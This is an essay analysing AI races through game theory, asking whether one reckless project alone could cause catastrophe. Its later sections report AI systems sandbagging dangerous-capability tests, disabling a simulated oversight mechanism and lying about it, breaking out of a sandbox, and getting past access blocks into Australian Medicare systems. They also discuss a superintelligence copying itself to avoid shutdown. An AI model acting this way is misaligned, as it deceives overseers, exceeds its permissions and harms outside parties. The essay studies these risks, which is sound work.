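# Whether AI catastrophe requires both rivals to race

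## The game of chicken and the four outcomes of an AI race

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One of its standard models, the game of chicken, is named after a dare in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both may die. When the model is applied to artificial intelligence (AI), the drivers represent two states, each trying to build the most advanced AI first, and the crash represents a catastrophe that follows when both build in haste. In this model, catastrophe happens only if both states race. If either holds back, the other wins and everyone survives.

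Some people who worry about AI reject that last step. They argue that a single reckless project could lose control of its AI and ruin everyone, including the state that held back. The two views give different advice to a government whose rival refuses to slow down, because they disagree about how a state should rank four possible outcomes.

### Racing, misaligned AI and loss of control

In the simplest model, each state can either race, by putting speed ahead of safety in building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), or restrain, by holding back. Real policy comes in degrees. A government can hurry one programme and slow another, or delay a release for a month while engineers finish testing. The model leaves out these degrees and distinguishes only between a state that will release a system with known gaps in its safety work in order to be first and a state that will wait.

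Much of that safety work aims to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. Misalignment can arise because developers train a modern AI system rather than writing out its goals. They adjust it repeatedly until its behaviour scores well on whatever they are measuring, but a system can score well while pursuing something else. Misalignment can exist without loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If the developers notice the fault and can still switch the system off, they may face nothing worse than an expensive repair. The catastrophe at issue here occurs when people lose control of a misaligned system and the damage spreads far enough to ruin both states.

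Racing makes the catastrophe more likely because finding and fixing misalignment takes time, and a racing state has chosen to spend its time on other things. The dispute is over whether one racing state is enough to cause it.

### The table and its four payoffs

A payoff is a number that stands for how good an outcome is for a state once everything the state cares about is in the reckoning: survival, wealth, power over its rival, standing at home. With two states and two choices each there are four outcomes, and so four payoffs. Their usual letters come from the literature on the prisoner's dilemma, one of the games below:

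- T, for temptation: the state races while its rival restrains. This state is the lone racer.
- R, for reward: both restrain.
- S, for the sucker's payoff: the state restrains while its rival races.
- P, for punishment: both race.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | R | S |
| State races | T | P |

Below, both states rank the outcomes in the same way, so one set of letters serves for both. This is a simplification, since a state far ahead in AI might rank them differently from a state far behind. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the same simplification in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a collection of 1,535 invented scenarios for testing how language models choose in strategic situations. They argue that unequal games mix up the question of whether to cooperate with differences of power or information between the players. The table also treats each government as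 a single decision-maker. Game theory does not require this, and O'Neill (1990) points out in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* that modellers have also treated electorates and military-industrial complexes as players.

An analysis has to include all four outcomes, because leaving one out can decide the answer in advance. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. W. G. Nicholson, who wrote the memorandum, considered what would happen if Britain alone built, if Russia alone built and if both built, and he favoured building. He never considered the case in which neither built, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

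To find out what a state will do, compare its payoffs one column at a time. If the rival restrains, the comparison is between R and T. If the rival races, it is between S and P. The choice with the higher payoff in a column is the state's best reply to that choice by the rival. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither state wants to change alone, which is to say that each choice is a best reply to the other. For a table in which both states have the same ranking, the conditions are short:

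- Both restraining is an equilibrium when R is at least as good as T.
- Both racing is an equilibrium when P is at least as good as S.
- One racing and one restraining is an equilibrium when T is at least as good as R and S is at least as good as P.

An equilibrium is stable in the sense that no state gains by moving away from it alone, but it need not be good for anyone.

### Four ways to rank the outcomes

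In the tables below, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 is its worst. The first number in each cell is state A's and the second is state B's.

In chicken the order from best to worst is T, R, S, P.

| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each state would most like to race alone, but would rather yield than race if the other is certain to race. So there are two equilibria in which the states make definite choices. In each, one state races and the other yields, but the table does not determine which state races.

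There is also a third equilibrium, in which each state leaves its choice to chance. Suppose the rival races with probability q. On average, racing then brings a state (1 − q)T + qP, and restraining brings (1 − q)R + qS. The two are equal when

q = (T − R) / [(T − R) + (S − P)]

If each state races with this probability, neither can gain by changing its strategy. The size of the payoffs now matters as well as their order. The table's numbers, taken at face value, give q = 1/2, so both states race a quarter of the time. If the crash is far worse, with P at −97 and the other payoffs unchanged, the chance that each state races falls to 1 in 100, and the chance that both do falls to 1 in 10,000.

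Some nuclear strategists reached a similar conclusion about war between nuclear powers. According to *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, a work on the logic of nuclear threats, one school of theorists argues that the probability of such a war approaches zero as war becomes more destructive, which leaves accidents as the gravest danger. Another school assumes this by modeling the nuclear rivalry as a game of chicken, in which conflict is the worst outcome for both sides.

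The prisoner's dilemma has the order T, R, P, S.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here racing is each state's best reply to whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which leaves each with 2, though each would get 3 if neither raced. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives the example of national defence. Each citizen does better by not paying, whatever the others do, so voluntary funding fails and the state has to impose taxes. States have no such remedy because no international authority can make and enforce rules for them, and Jervis starts from that absence.

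One of Cobben and colleagues' scenarios applies the ranking to AI companies instead of states. The narrator, head of machine learning at an invented firm, must either delay a system that will manage power grids and financial routing until the alignment work is complete, or release it early with known gaps. A competitor faces the same choice. Rushing alone would bring a dominant market position and a huge bonus. If both delay, they probably split the market. If both rush, under-aligned systems spread around the world, but the narrator still prefers that to being the only one who waited. A language model wrote this story to fit a ranking it had been given, so the story illustrates the prisoner's dilemma but is not evidence that companies or states are in one.

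Chicken and the prisoner's dilemma have the same two best outcomes and differ only in which outcome is worst. The worst outcome in chicken is P, the joint race, while in the prisoner's dilemma it is S, being the one who held back. Because of this difference, a state facing a rival that is sure to race will race too in the prisoner's dilemma but yield in chicken. Jervis describes how a prisoner's dilemma can turn into chicken if a breakdown becomes so damaging that both sides rank it last.

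Governments argue about this comparison, though seldom in these terms. Jervis cites the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how bad S would be. Opponents thought the country had enough margin of safety to survive a Russian lead. Advocates held that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

In the stag hunt, which also goes by the names trust dilemma and assurance game, the order is R, T, P, S.

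| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In Rousseau's story, hunters who all keep to their posts will catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who runs after a rabbit gets the rabbit and leaves the others with nothing. Everybody prefers the stag. In Jervis's version, the hunters are states, the stag is disarmament, and the rabbit is keeping one's weapons. The payoffs differ from the prisoner's dilemma only in that R now ranks above T, so a state no longer wants to race against a rival that restrains. This makes mutual restraint a second equilibrium, alongside mutual racing.

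Mistrust can still lead the states to race. A state does better by restraining only if the chance that its rival races is below (R − T) / [(R − T) + (P − S)], which is one half with the table's numbers. If restraining alone were ruinous, say with S at −97, racing would be the better choice once that chance exceeded 1 in 100. Jervis similarly argues that a hunter who will starve if he misses today's meal is likely to go for the rabbit even if he likes venison and trusts his companions. O'Neill records that most game theorists had never heard of this game or had dismissed it as trivial, since one of its equilibria is ideal for both players. Political scientists took it seriously sooner because governments, each fearing what the other will do, apparently do end up at the bad equilibrium.

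The last of the four is harmony, with the order R, T, S, P.

| Harmony | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A races | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

In this game, each state does best to hold back even if its rival races, so the only equilibrium is for both to hold back. Researchers rarely study the game because its solution is obvious. Cobben and colleagues include a closely related game, No Conflict, in only 28 of their scenarios, to check that the language models respond to the payoffs at all.

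Two comparisons are enough to tell the four games apart.

| | P beats S: race against a racer | S beats P: yield to a racer |
|---|---|---|
| T beats R: race against a restrained rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| R beats T: restrain with a restrained rival | Stag hunt | Harmony |

All four assume that both states prefer joint restraint to a joint race. A state with the opposite preference faces no dilemma, and game theorists call that case deadlock.

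This grid makes the flaw in Nicholson's memorandum easier to see. He thought Britain would be much worse off if Russia built its railway alone than if both built, so P beat S, which rules out chicken and harmony. But he left out R, the payoff if neither built. Without it, we can't tell whether Britain was in a prisoner's dilemma, and would have built regardless of what Russia did, or in a stag hunt, and would gladly have saved the money if Russia had done the same.

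A description in words often leaves the ranking of outcomes open in this way. Cobben and colleagues had a language model go through 604 AI risks that involve several actors and mark which of six standard games could fit each one. It marked three on average, partly because they had told it to be generous. But the ambiguity is real, since two people can agree on every event in an AI race and still disagree about which outcome a government would like least. The researchers roughly match races for capability with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. An AI race has elements of all three, so calling it a game of chicken is already a claim about the payoffs.

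### How the driving game entered strategy

People used the game of chicken in arguments for years before anyone put its outcomes in a table. The best-known account is in the philosopher Bertrand Russell's *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959), which used the game to criticize the policy that John Foster Dulles, then the American secretary of state, called brinkmanship. Two drivers speed toward each other from opposite ends of a long straight road, each keeping the wheels of one side on the white line. The first to leave the line becomes an object of contempt, and the other shouts "Chicken!" as he passes. Russell wrote that boys who play this game risk only their own lives, while statesmen risk those of hundreds of millions, and he blamed both sides for playing.

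He also expected that the two sides might play safely a few times, but that sooner or later they would dread losing face more than nuclear annihilation, and neither would swerve. In the letters used above, S would fall below P. Chicken would then become the prisoner's dilemma even if the weapons stayed the same, because payoffs depend on how leaders feel about an outcome as well as on what happens in it.

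O'Neill dates Russell's first use of the comparison to 1957 and credits the table to Anatol Rapoport, another noted peace activist, who defined it in 1965. Between those years, strategists such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn discussed the highway story without a table. O'Neill presents this history as part of a larger argument that game theory influenced early nuclear strategy much less than people later supposed.

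Glenn Snyder, a political scientist at the University at Buffalo, then used his 1971 article, *"Prisoner's Dilemma" and "Chicken" Models in International Politics*, to compare the two games as models of how states deal with one another. In *The Deterrence Project*, Zagare (2018) calls the article seminal and reports that it began as the first working paper of a centre for conflict studies that Snyder directed. In a 1977 book, Snyder and his colleague Paul Diesing tested several theories and models of crisis bargaining against sixteen case studies.

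Jervis, writing in the same decade, said that chicken differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that both sides share an interest in avoiding a breakdown. This wording is a little loose, since both sides in the prisoner's dilemma would also rather cooperate than see cooperation collapse. The difference is that in chicken a state will accept exploitation to prevent the collapse. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it will stand firm. The methods Jervis lists are binding commitments, a show of irrationality, interference with communications, and pretending not to understand the situation.

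If a government announces that it will race no matter what, the effect depends on the game. In chicken, a rival that believes the announcement restrains itself. In a stag hunt, the announcement removes the rival's only reason to restrain itself, so both race. It makes no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where the rival would race anyway, or in harmony, where the rival would restrain itself anyway.

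Scholars have not settled which game fits even the nuclear case. O'Neill reports that Zagare set out axioms for mutual deterrence and derived a prisoner's dilemma from them, while Steven Brams and Marc Kilgour criticised the axioms and arrived at chicken. In a foreword to a later edition of Russell's book, Ken Coates grants that the Cuban missile crisis was a game of chicken at sea and that Khrushchev swerved. But he adds that the Soviet government concluded it must never back down like that again and began an enormous nuclear build-up. A table for a single encounter leaves out that reaction, as well as the new nuclear powers whose arrival, Coates thinks, soon made chicken a poor guide.

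Despite these disagreements, in every version of the driving story a driver who leaves the white line faces contempt but is safe whatever the other driver does, because a crash takes two cars. Caution doesn't give the company officer in Cobben and colleagues' scenario quite the same protection. The narrator ranks rushing alone as the best case but admits that it makes the system riskier for everyone, including the cautious competitor. That ranking can hold if the risk is small enough. Does it still hold if one driver can cause the crash alone?

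## What the collision picture assumes

A game can still be chicken when one driver is able to cause the crash alone. This sounds wrong because the driving story joins three claims that are easy to accept together:

- Nothing terrible happens if only one side drives on.
- The side that swerves loses standing but is safe.
- Swerving is therefore the best reply to a driver who will not swerve.

In Russell's game of chicken, a driver who swerves is safe because the cars crash only if both drivers keep going. Swerving is therefore the best reply to a driver who won't swerve, because contempt is easier to bear than death. Either step in this reasoning can fail when the drivers are states and the cars are AI projects.

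### What the chicken ranking requires

Only the claim about the best reply, that restraining is better than racing when the rival races (S above P), is part of the chicken ranking. Chicken also requires that racing be better than restraining when the rival restrains (T above R). S does not have to be safe, only less bad than P.

As an illustration, suppose a state gains 40 if it races while its rival restrains, and the rival gains nothing. If both race or both restrain, each gains 20. A catastrophe lowers each state's payoff by 100, so each percentage point of risk lowers its expected payoff by 1. If both restrain, there is no risk.

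| Risk with one racer | Risk with two racers | T | R | S | P | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 40 | 20 | 0 | −30 | Chicken |
| 10% | 50% | 30 | 20 | −10 | −30 | Chicken |
| 10% | 25% | 30 | 20 | −10 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 0% | 10% | 40 | 20 | 0 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |

The top row represents the driving story. With risks of 10% and 50%, a lone racer has a 10% chance of ruining both states, so the state that yields is not safe. The game is still chicken, and yielding is still the better reply to a racer, because joining in would raise the risk from 10% to 50%.

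If the risk from a joint race is only 25%, the state does better to race instead, because joining in adds 15 points of risk but recovers 20 points of prize. The lone racer is as dangerous as before, but a second racer adds less danger.

In the bottom row, as in the driving story, a single racer is harmless and the state that yields is perfectly safe. Yet the state should race, because a 10% risk of catastrophe does not outweigh what it loses by yielding. So the claims about cause and safety can both be true even when yielding is not the best reply. Russell worried that leaders might come to dread losing face more than annihilation, in which case yielding would again not be their best reply.

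The situation is a game of chicken only if a lone racer is not too dangerous. In this example, if racing alone carries more than a 20% risk of catastrophe, it is worth less than joint restraint, so neither rival is tempted to do it.

Arguments for yielding often rest instead on comparing defeat with catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents a model that treats the two as equally bad, but concedes that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on years of running Intelligence Rising, an exercise in which players act out an AI race. It similarly argues that if Western states lost the race but kept their autonomy and values, they would still be far better off than after a global catastrophe.

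Both judgements seem right, but neither means that S is better than P. If a lone racer can lose control of its AI, S carries some chance of catastrophe as well as defeat, while P carries some chance of victory. With the example's risks of 10% and 25%, a state can much prefer plain defeat to catastrophe and still do better to race. The paper on hardware guarantees even notes that this preference could make breaking an agreement somewhat more tempting, especially when the risk of catastrophe is low. A state that races may lose to its rival, and that loss hurts less if defeat is not as bad as destruction.

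### Two meanings of "it takes two"

Someone who says that a catastrophe requires two racers may mean that one project alone could not physically cause it. We can test this by imagining that one project stops while the other continues exactly as before. If the catastrophe can still happen, it does not require two projects.

The same words can also mean that nobody would be so reckless without an opponent. We can test this reading by removing the opponent altogether and asking whether the remaining developer would still cut corners.

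Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, describes a model in which the least careful developer alone sets the risk for everyone, although a developer with no competitors would choose to be safer. In this model, one project is enough to cause a catastrophe, but no developer would take so large a risk without a rival.

If a catastrophe physically requires two projects, a government can protect itself immediately by stopping its own. If the rivalry matters only because it makes people hurry, stopping helps only when the rival notices, believes what it sees and decides to slow down. The rival might instead treat the pause as a chance to extend its lead, or it might keep hurrying for other reasons, such as profit or fear of a third competitor.

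### Four disasters compared

| Case | Who can cause the disaster | Does yielding protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars | Only both drivers together | Yes |
| A rocked boat | The person rocking it | Yes, if the rocking then stops |
| A nuclear first strike | The attacker | Not once the attack has happened |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Anyone who explodes a bomb | No |

In all four cases, the opponent gives someone a reason to take the risk. People play the driving game against another driver, rock a boat to frighten someone, and launch missiles at an enemy. But only the car crash physically needs both parties. "It takes two" is therefore right about the motive in all four cases, but right about the physical cause only in the car crash.

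Even with cars, safety depends on having somewhere to go. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, gives the example of a driver who blocks a road by parking his car across it. He has stopped completely, but another driver can still decide to hit him. Russell's drivers are safe when they swerve because they leave the other car's path, but a state that stops its own AI project may still be in the path of its rival's.

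In Schelling's example of the rocked boat, one person can put two people at risk of drowning. If someone in a rowing boat says "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both", the other passenger won't believe it, since nobody wants to drown. But the person making the threat can rock the boat so that it might tip over. This creates a real danger, which the other passenger can end by rowing. Similarly, in Schelling's example of two climbers roped together on a slope, one can edge towards the drop, where a slip would pull both over, until the other gives way.

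To show what an ideal threat of this kind would need, Schelling imagines a box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, with a known chance of starting a total war, and nobody can stop it until the other side complies. The chance has to be small, because the war might start before the other side has time to comply. He suggests a risk of 1% for each week of refusal. The total risk would reach nearly 10% after ten weeks and about 41% after a year, so the other side has a strong reason to give in early.

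Schelling thought that limited war worked similarly. A small war in Europe would raise the risk of all-out war for both sides, and the enemy could reduce that risk by withdrawing or settling. The larger war could start through panic, a false alarm or a misread signal, without either government choosing it. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, likewise include accidents and self-control among the sources of risk in a nuclear crisis.

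Schelling's rocking boat fits the game of chicken even though one person can sink it. Yielding protects the other passenger because the person rocking the boat wants something and has no reason to continue once he gets it. He may also lose his nerve before the other yields, so Schelling warns that starting a risky action does not guarantee a win.

An AI race resembles the boat case only if the racer would slow down once its rival gave way. A state that races because it fears coming second might slow down. But if the state is racing to reach superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), the danger comes from the superintelligence itself, which is no safer after the rival gives way unless the state uses the extra time for safety work.

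A successful nuclear first strike may still ruin the attacker. *Self-assured destruction* (Robock and Toon, 2012) argues that smoke from a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could block enough sunlight to cause a nuclear winter, so an attack by either side could be suicidal. Mutual assured destruction relies on the victim shooting back, but here the smoke from the victim's burning cities harms the attacker even if the victim does nothing. Holding fire doesn't save the victim either, though giving in earlier might have prevented the attack, as rowing does in the boat example.

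Most of the article's figures describe wars in which both sides fire. If India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities, temperatures would fall below those of the Little Ice Age, a cold period between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries. Farm output in parts of the United States and China would drop by about 20% for four years and 10% for a decade. Those 100 bombs hold about 0.03% of the explosive power of the world's nuclear arsenal, so one large power could plausibly do at least as much damage by itself. But a strike on remote missile silos might start fewer fires than a strike on cities.

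The climate estimates are also disputed. *Climatic Consequences of Nuclear Conflict*, an online collection of Robock's work, lists a comment that he and two colleagues published in 2019 on a rival assessment of a regional nuclear war.

If a government believes that its own attack would ruin it, T falls below R, and it no longer wants to strike even a defenceless rival. A government that has never heard of nuclear winter, or doubts it, feels no such restraint. Robock and Toon complain that military planners treat the environmental effects as collateral damage. The title of their 2017 article with two colleagues calls Asia "unaware" that nuclear war would bring self-assured destruction. Likewise, the prospect of a runaway AI destroying its maker can restrain a state only if it thinks its own project might run away.

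The closest historical parallel to a single project that endangers everyone comes from the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. In 1942, Robert Oppenheimer told Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, that the heat of a bomb might set off nuclear fusion in its surroundings. The physicists feared that a single bomb, no matter who built it, could start a chain reaction in the atmosphere or the ocean that would end life on earth.

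Polborn quotes several recollections of this fear. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, wrote that Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a chain reaction would stay under control, and that the prospect did not please Hitler. Hans Bethe was sure the atmosphere would not ignite. On the drive to the first test, Enrico Fermi joked that ignition would take a miracle and put the chance of a miracle at about 10%.

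According to a passage that Polborn takes from the historian Richard Rhodes, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above roughly three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the work went on. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy". In any one model of the explosion, the atmosphere either ignites or doesn't, and the uncertainty is about whether the physicists have the right model. For example, the designers of an early hydrogen bomb misjudged one of the isotopes in its fuel, and the test released two and a half times the predicted energy. Polborn suggests that 1% might have been a more realistic figure for ignition, which is more than 3,000 times Compton's limit.

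That kind of uncertainty also determines how much danger a second bomb project would have added. Ignition depended on the physics, so if the first bomb didn't ignite the air, a similar bomb built by someone else wouldn't have either. A second project therefore added hardly any risk of ignition, while a country that gave up its own project risked losing the war as well. On those assumptions P is better than S, so the game isn't chicken.

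Compton wrote in his memoir that his first reaction was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. This treats the decision as a choice between defeat and catastrophe, like a driver's decision to swerve. But American restraint would have removed the risk only if Germany could win without exploding a bomb of its own. Otherwise the Americans would have accepted defeat and still faced the risk. Compton might still have felt that it was worse to cause the end of the world than to suffer it, which is a moral reason for restraint but would not have made anyone safer.

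The German effort never produced a bomb. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans went ahead with their first test in July, while still at war with Japan. Germany's project had done most to start the race, but its absence did not protect anyone from that test. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly contrasts a nuclear standoff, where waiting means survival, with its model of an AI race, where a player that waits does not change the likelihood of catastrophe.

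### Who has described AI rivalry as chicken

Few published works set out an AI rivalry as a game of chicken, with the four outcomes ranked and the crash identified. The largest collection comes from Cobben and colleagues, who include 379 chicken scenarios in their test of language models. Only the prisoner's dilemma has more, with 490. The chicken scenarios don't share a single crash, because each starts from a different AI risk. Like the company officer's story, every scenario in the collection was invented to fit a ranking, so none is evidence about real rivalries. When two people sorted 30 of the scenarios into the six games without seeing the payoffs, they agreed on 26.

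Sometimes the physical claim is part of the definition. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which pits simulated humans against AI agents in simple games, describes chicken as a game designed to model "catastrophic mutual actions". This familiar description fits two cars. Taken literally, though, it implies that a game cannot be chicken if one racer alone can cause the catastrophe, and the example with risks of 10% and 50% is a counterexample.

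Other writers use the language of chicken without ranking the outcomes, as the game requires. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) urges the United States and China to move beyond brinkmanship to arms control. He fears at least two disasters. One is a war over Taiwan, where a single company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. He imagines China claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports, leaving the United States to decide whether to resist. This has the structure of chicken, because a war would require both sides to stand firm and either could avoid it by giving way. His other fear is that humanity will be destroyed by an "alien intelligence" of its own making. He blames this danger on unconstrained races between companies and between superpowers. Rivalry is therefore the incentive in his account, but it does not follow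 that two projects would have to fail for the disaster to happen.

Some formal models explicitly allow one side's failure to be enough for catastrophe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that both lose everything if disaster strikes, where the risk depends on how far the leading firm has outrun safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a catastrophe can follow when "one or both sides rush", and that it would be ruinous for all. It examines how bad a loss of control would have to be before a state would pause even though its rival kept racing. This is the comparison between S and P, although the paper doesn't call any of its four strategic situations chicken.

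Whether catastrophe requires both rivals to race depends heavily on the kind of catastrophe. A state can avoid a war over Taiwan by conceding. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the AI policy think tank IAPS, considers an American superintelligence that its makers fail to align or control. Such a system could disempower both the United States and China, even if China had held back from racing.

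## How one project could cause a catastrophe alone

For China, a runaway American superintelligence would be no better than an American victory. Oscar Delaney, who wrote the IAPS analysis, makes this point in two sentences while collecting arguments from other writers, not all of which he endorses. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A frontier project may build an AI system that it cannot control.
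2. The harm would not stop at the builder's border.
3. A state that held back could not shield itself in time.
4. A project can be reckless even without a foreign rival.

The first three premises describe a chain of events that must all happen. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of losing control of a powerful system, the harm would then have a 50% chance of spreading abroad, and other states would then have a 50% chance of failing to stop it. The project has a 7.5% chance of ruining a state that held back. The fourth premise is the reason to think the 30% would not drop to almost nothing once the rival stopped racing, rather than another event in the chain.

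People who accept all four premises can still disagree enormously about how likely a catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page that accompanies the book, they reject the idea that well-meaning people should try to build it first. They argue that it makes no difference who wins or how careful the winner is, because nobody knows how to make such a system do what its makers intend: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." On this view, a single project would be as dangerous as several competing ones.

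In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a more moderate case. They list loss of control as one of three dangers of an AI race, alongside losing to the rival and starting a war, and say that none of their scenarios is inevitable.

### Building an AI that nobody can control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review published in February 2026, uses the term "loss of control" only for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it has the opportunity.

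The tendency can come from ordinary training. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. During training, "get the coin" and "go to that spot" had produced identical behaviour, so the researchers couldn't have told the two goals apart by watching the agent. In another experiment, training with human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

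Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that engineers can fix such faults in time. They argue that problems this hard normally take a lot of trial and error to solve, and that superintelligence leaves no room for error. They compare AI developers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, who neglected their safety manuals but at least had manuals and a well-understood machine.

But developers have been learning by trial and error for years, on systems too weak to do lasting damage. When an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and hack them, people were still in charge and could change it. If AI systems become powerful gradually, developers may encounter a mild version of each fault before a fatal one. Some of the experts whose views the report summarises think catastrophe is implausible because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour,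 or because they doubt that AI systems will ever have the necessary abilities.

This objection depends on how reliable the tests are. Models now regularly recognise when a prompt is part of a test, according to the report. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. In another, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. These were artificial settings, and models that behave this way usually fail in basic ways or get caught. Developers do therefore catch faults, but fixing even a hundred faults found in testing tells them little about a fault that appears only when the system is not being tested.

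The report judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control. Agents failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The report also noted that the length of task an agent could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so such a judgement quickly becomes outdated. Within six months, agents had broken out of a test environment and into other organisations' computers.

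Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 evidence review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The incidents of 2026 make it harder to defend extreme confidence that there is no risk, but they don't establish that the risk is large.

### How the harm could cross a border

An AI system is software, so it can spread across borders. Rendall and colleagues argue that a superintelligence could copy itself through the internet as computer viruses do, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also cite Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term risks, who suggests that it might get foreign governments to let it in by sending its source code to those with little to lose and promising them world domination.

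An AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile. Rendall and colleagues mainly worry about harm as a by-product, for example if a system uses up resources that people need. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with the builders of a hydroelectric dam, who have nothing against ants but will flood an anthill that is in the way. The harm to people would be the same whichever country built the AI.

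Roussel and colleagues therefore call uncontrolled superintelligence a "public cost", meaning that it threatens both the developer and the rival. They contrast it with nuclear weapons, although the prospect of nuclear winter weakens the contrast.

In a small case from 2026, one developer's failure affected another country. On 18 June, an agent belonging to the American company OpenAI was researching public spending on medicine. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page records that the agent reportedly got past repeated access blocks, entered non-public areas of a statistics service run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and wrote files to an internal server. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information.

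An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government system, and nobody at the company noticed for about two months. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) assembles the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI found the intrusion in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and testing. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. Bot Mutiny counts four government systems that the agent reached, while Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, describes three of them only as potentially compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations.

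OpenAI had started looking because of a different incident, which it disclosed on 21 July. One of its agents had broken out of a sandbox (a closed testing environment), reached the internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a guide by the law firm Sparke Helmore. SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* reports that this happened during internal experiments. A system can therefore harm outsiders before its developer decides to release it.

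Australia has no frontier AI project of its own, yet a foreign developer's failure reached its government's computers. But the breach was far from a catastrophe. Neither Bot Mutiny nor the AI Incident Database reports that the agent copied itself or resisted shutdown, and human hackers have broken into foreign government systems many times without causing one. The breach is good evidence that the harm from a failure can cross a border, but not that the harm would be large.

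Some failures would also affect only the country where they began. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that the danger depends on how critical a system's setting is, what the system can access and what it has permission to do. A faulty system that could access only one country's power grid might black out only that country.

Loss of control can also be slow. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively give up control, as well as cases in which AI systems take it. A country whose officials and companies gradually handed their decisions to machines might lose control of its affairs while a more cautious neighbour did not. In that case, racing would mainly hurt the country that raced. The premise that one project could cause a catastrophe alone is most convincing for a highly capable agent with internet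 access. A far less capable agent of this kind got into the Medicare portal.

### Why holding back may not be a shield

Rendall and colleagues think that trying to switch off a superintelligence that had gone wrong would fail. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the system keeps running, so it would have a strong incentive to copy itself elsewhere, or to persuade people to leave it on, before anyone could switch it off.

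The state that held back cannot directly shut down the system, which is in another country. The data centres, the engineers and the records of what the system has done all belong to the project that failed. Short of sabotage, the cautious state has to rely on its rival to notice the failure, admit it and act.

Australia's experience with OpenAI suggests that governments can be slow to respond to news of an AI incident, even between friends. According to Bot Mutiny, Australian officials read the company's email the day after it arrived, told their own cyber-security agency four days later, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. The breach was minor and did not call for much haste. A government would presumably move faster in an obvious emergency, but it would have to know that there was one.

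Delaney is more optimistic about warning time. He thinks that if AI systems take months or years to go from automating AI research to superintelligence, China would probably have time to notice and respond, since it watches American projects closely. An unexpected jump in capability could still surprise it. But Delaney is describing a project that its owners still control, and a misaligned system that could deceive its developers might also deceive foreign spies.

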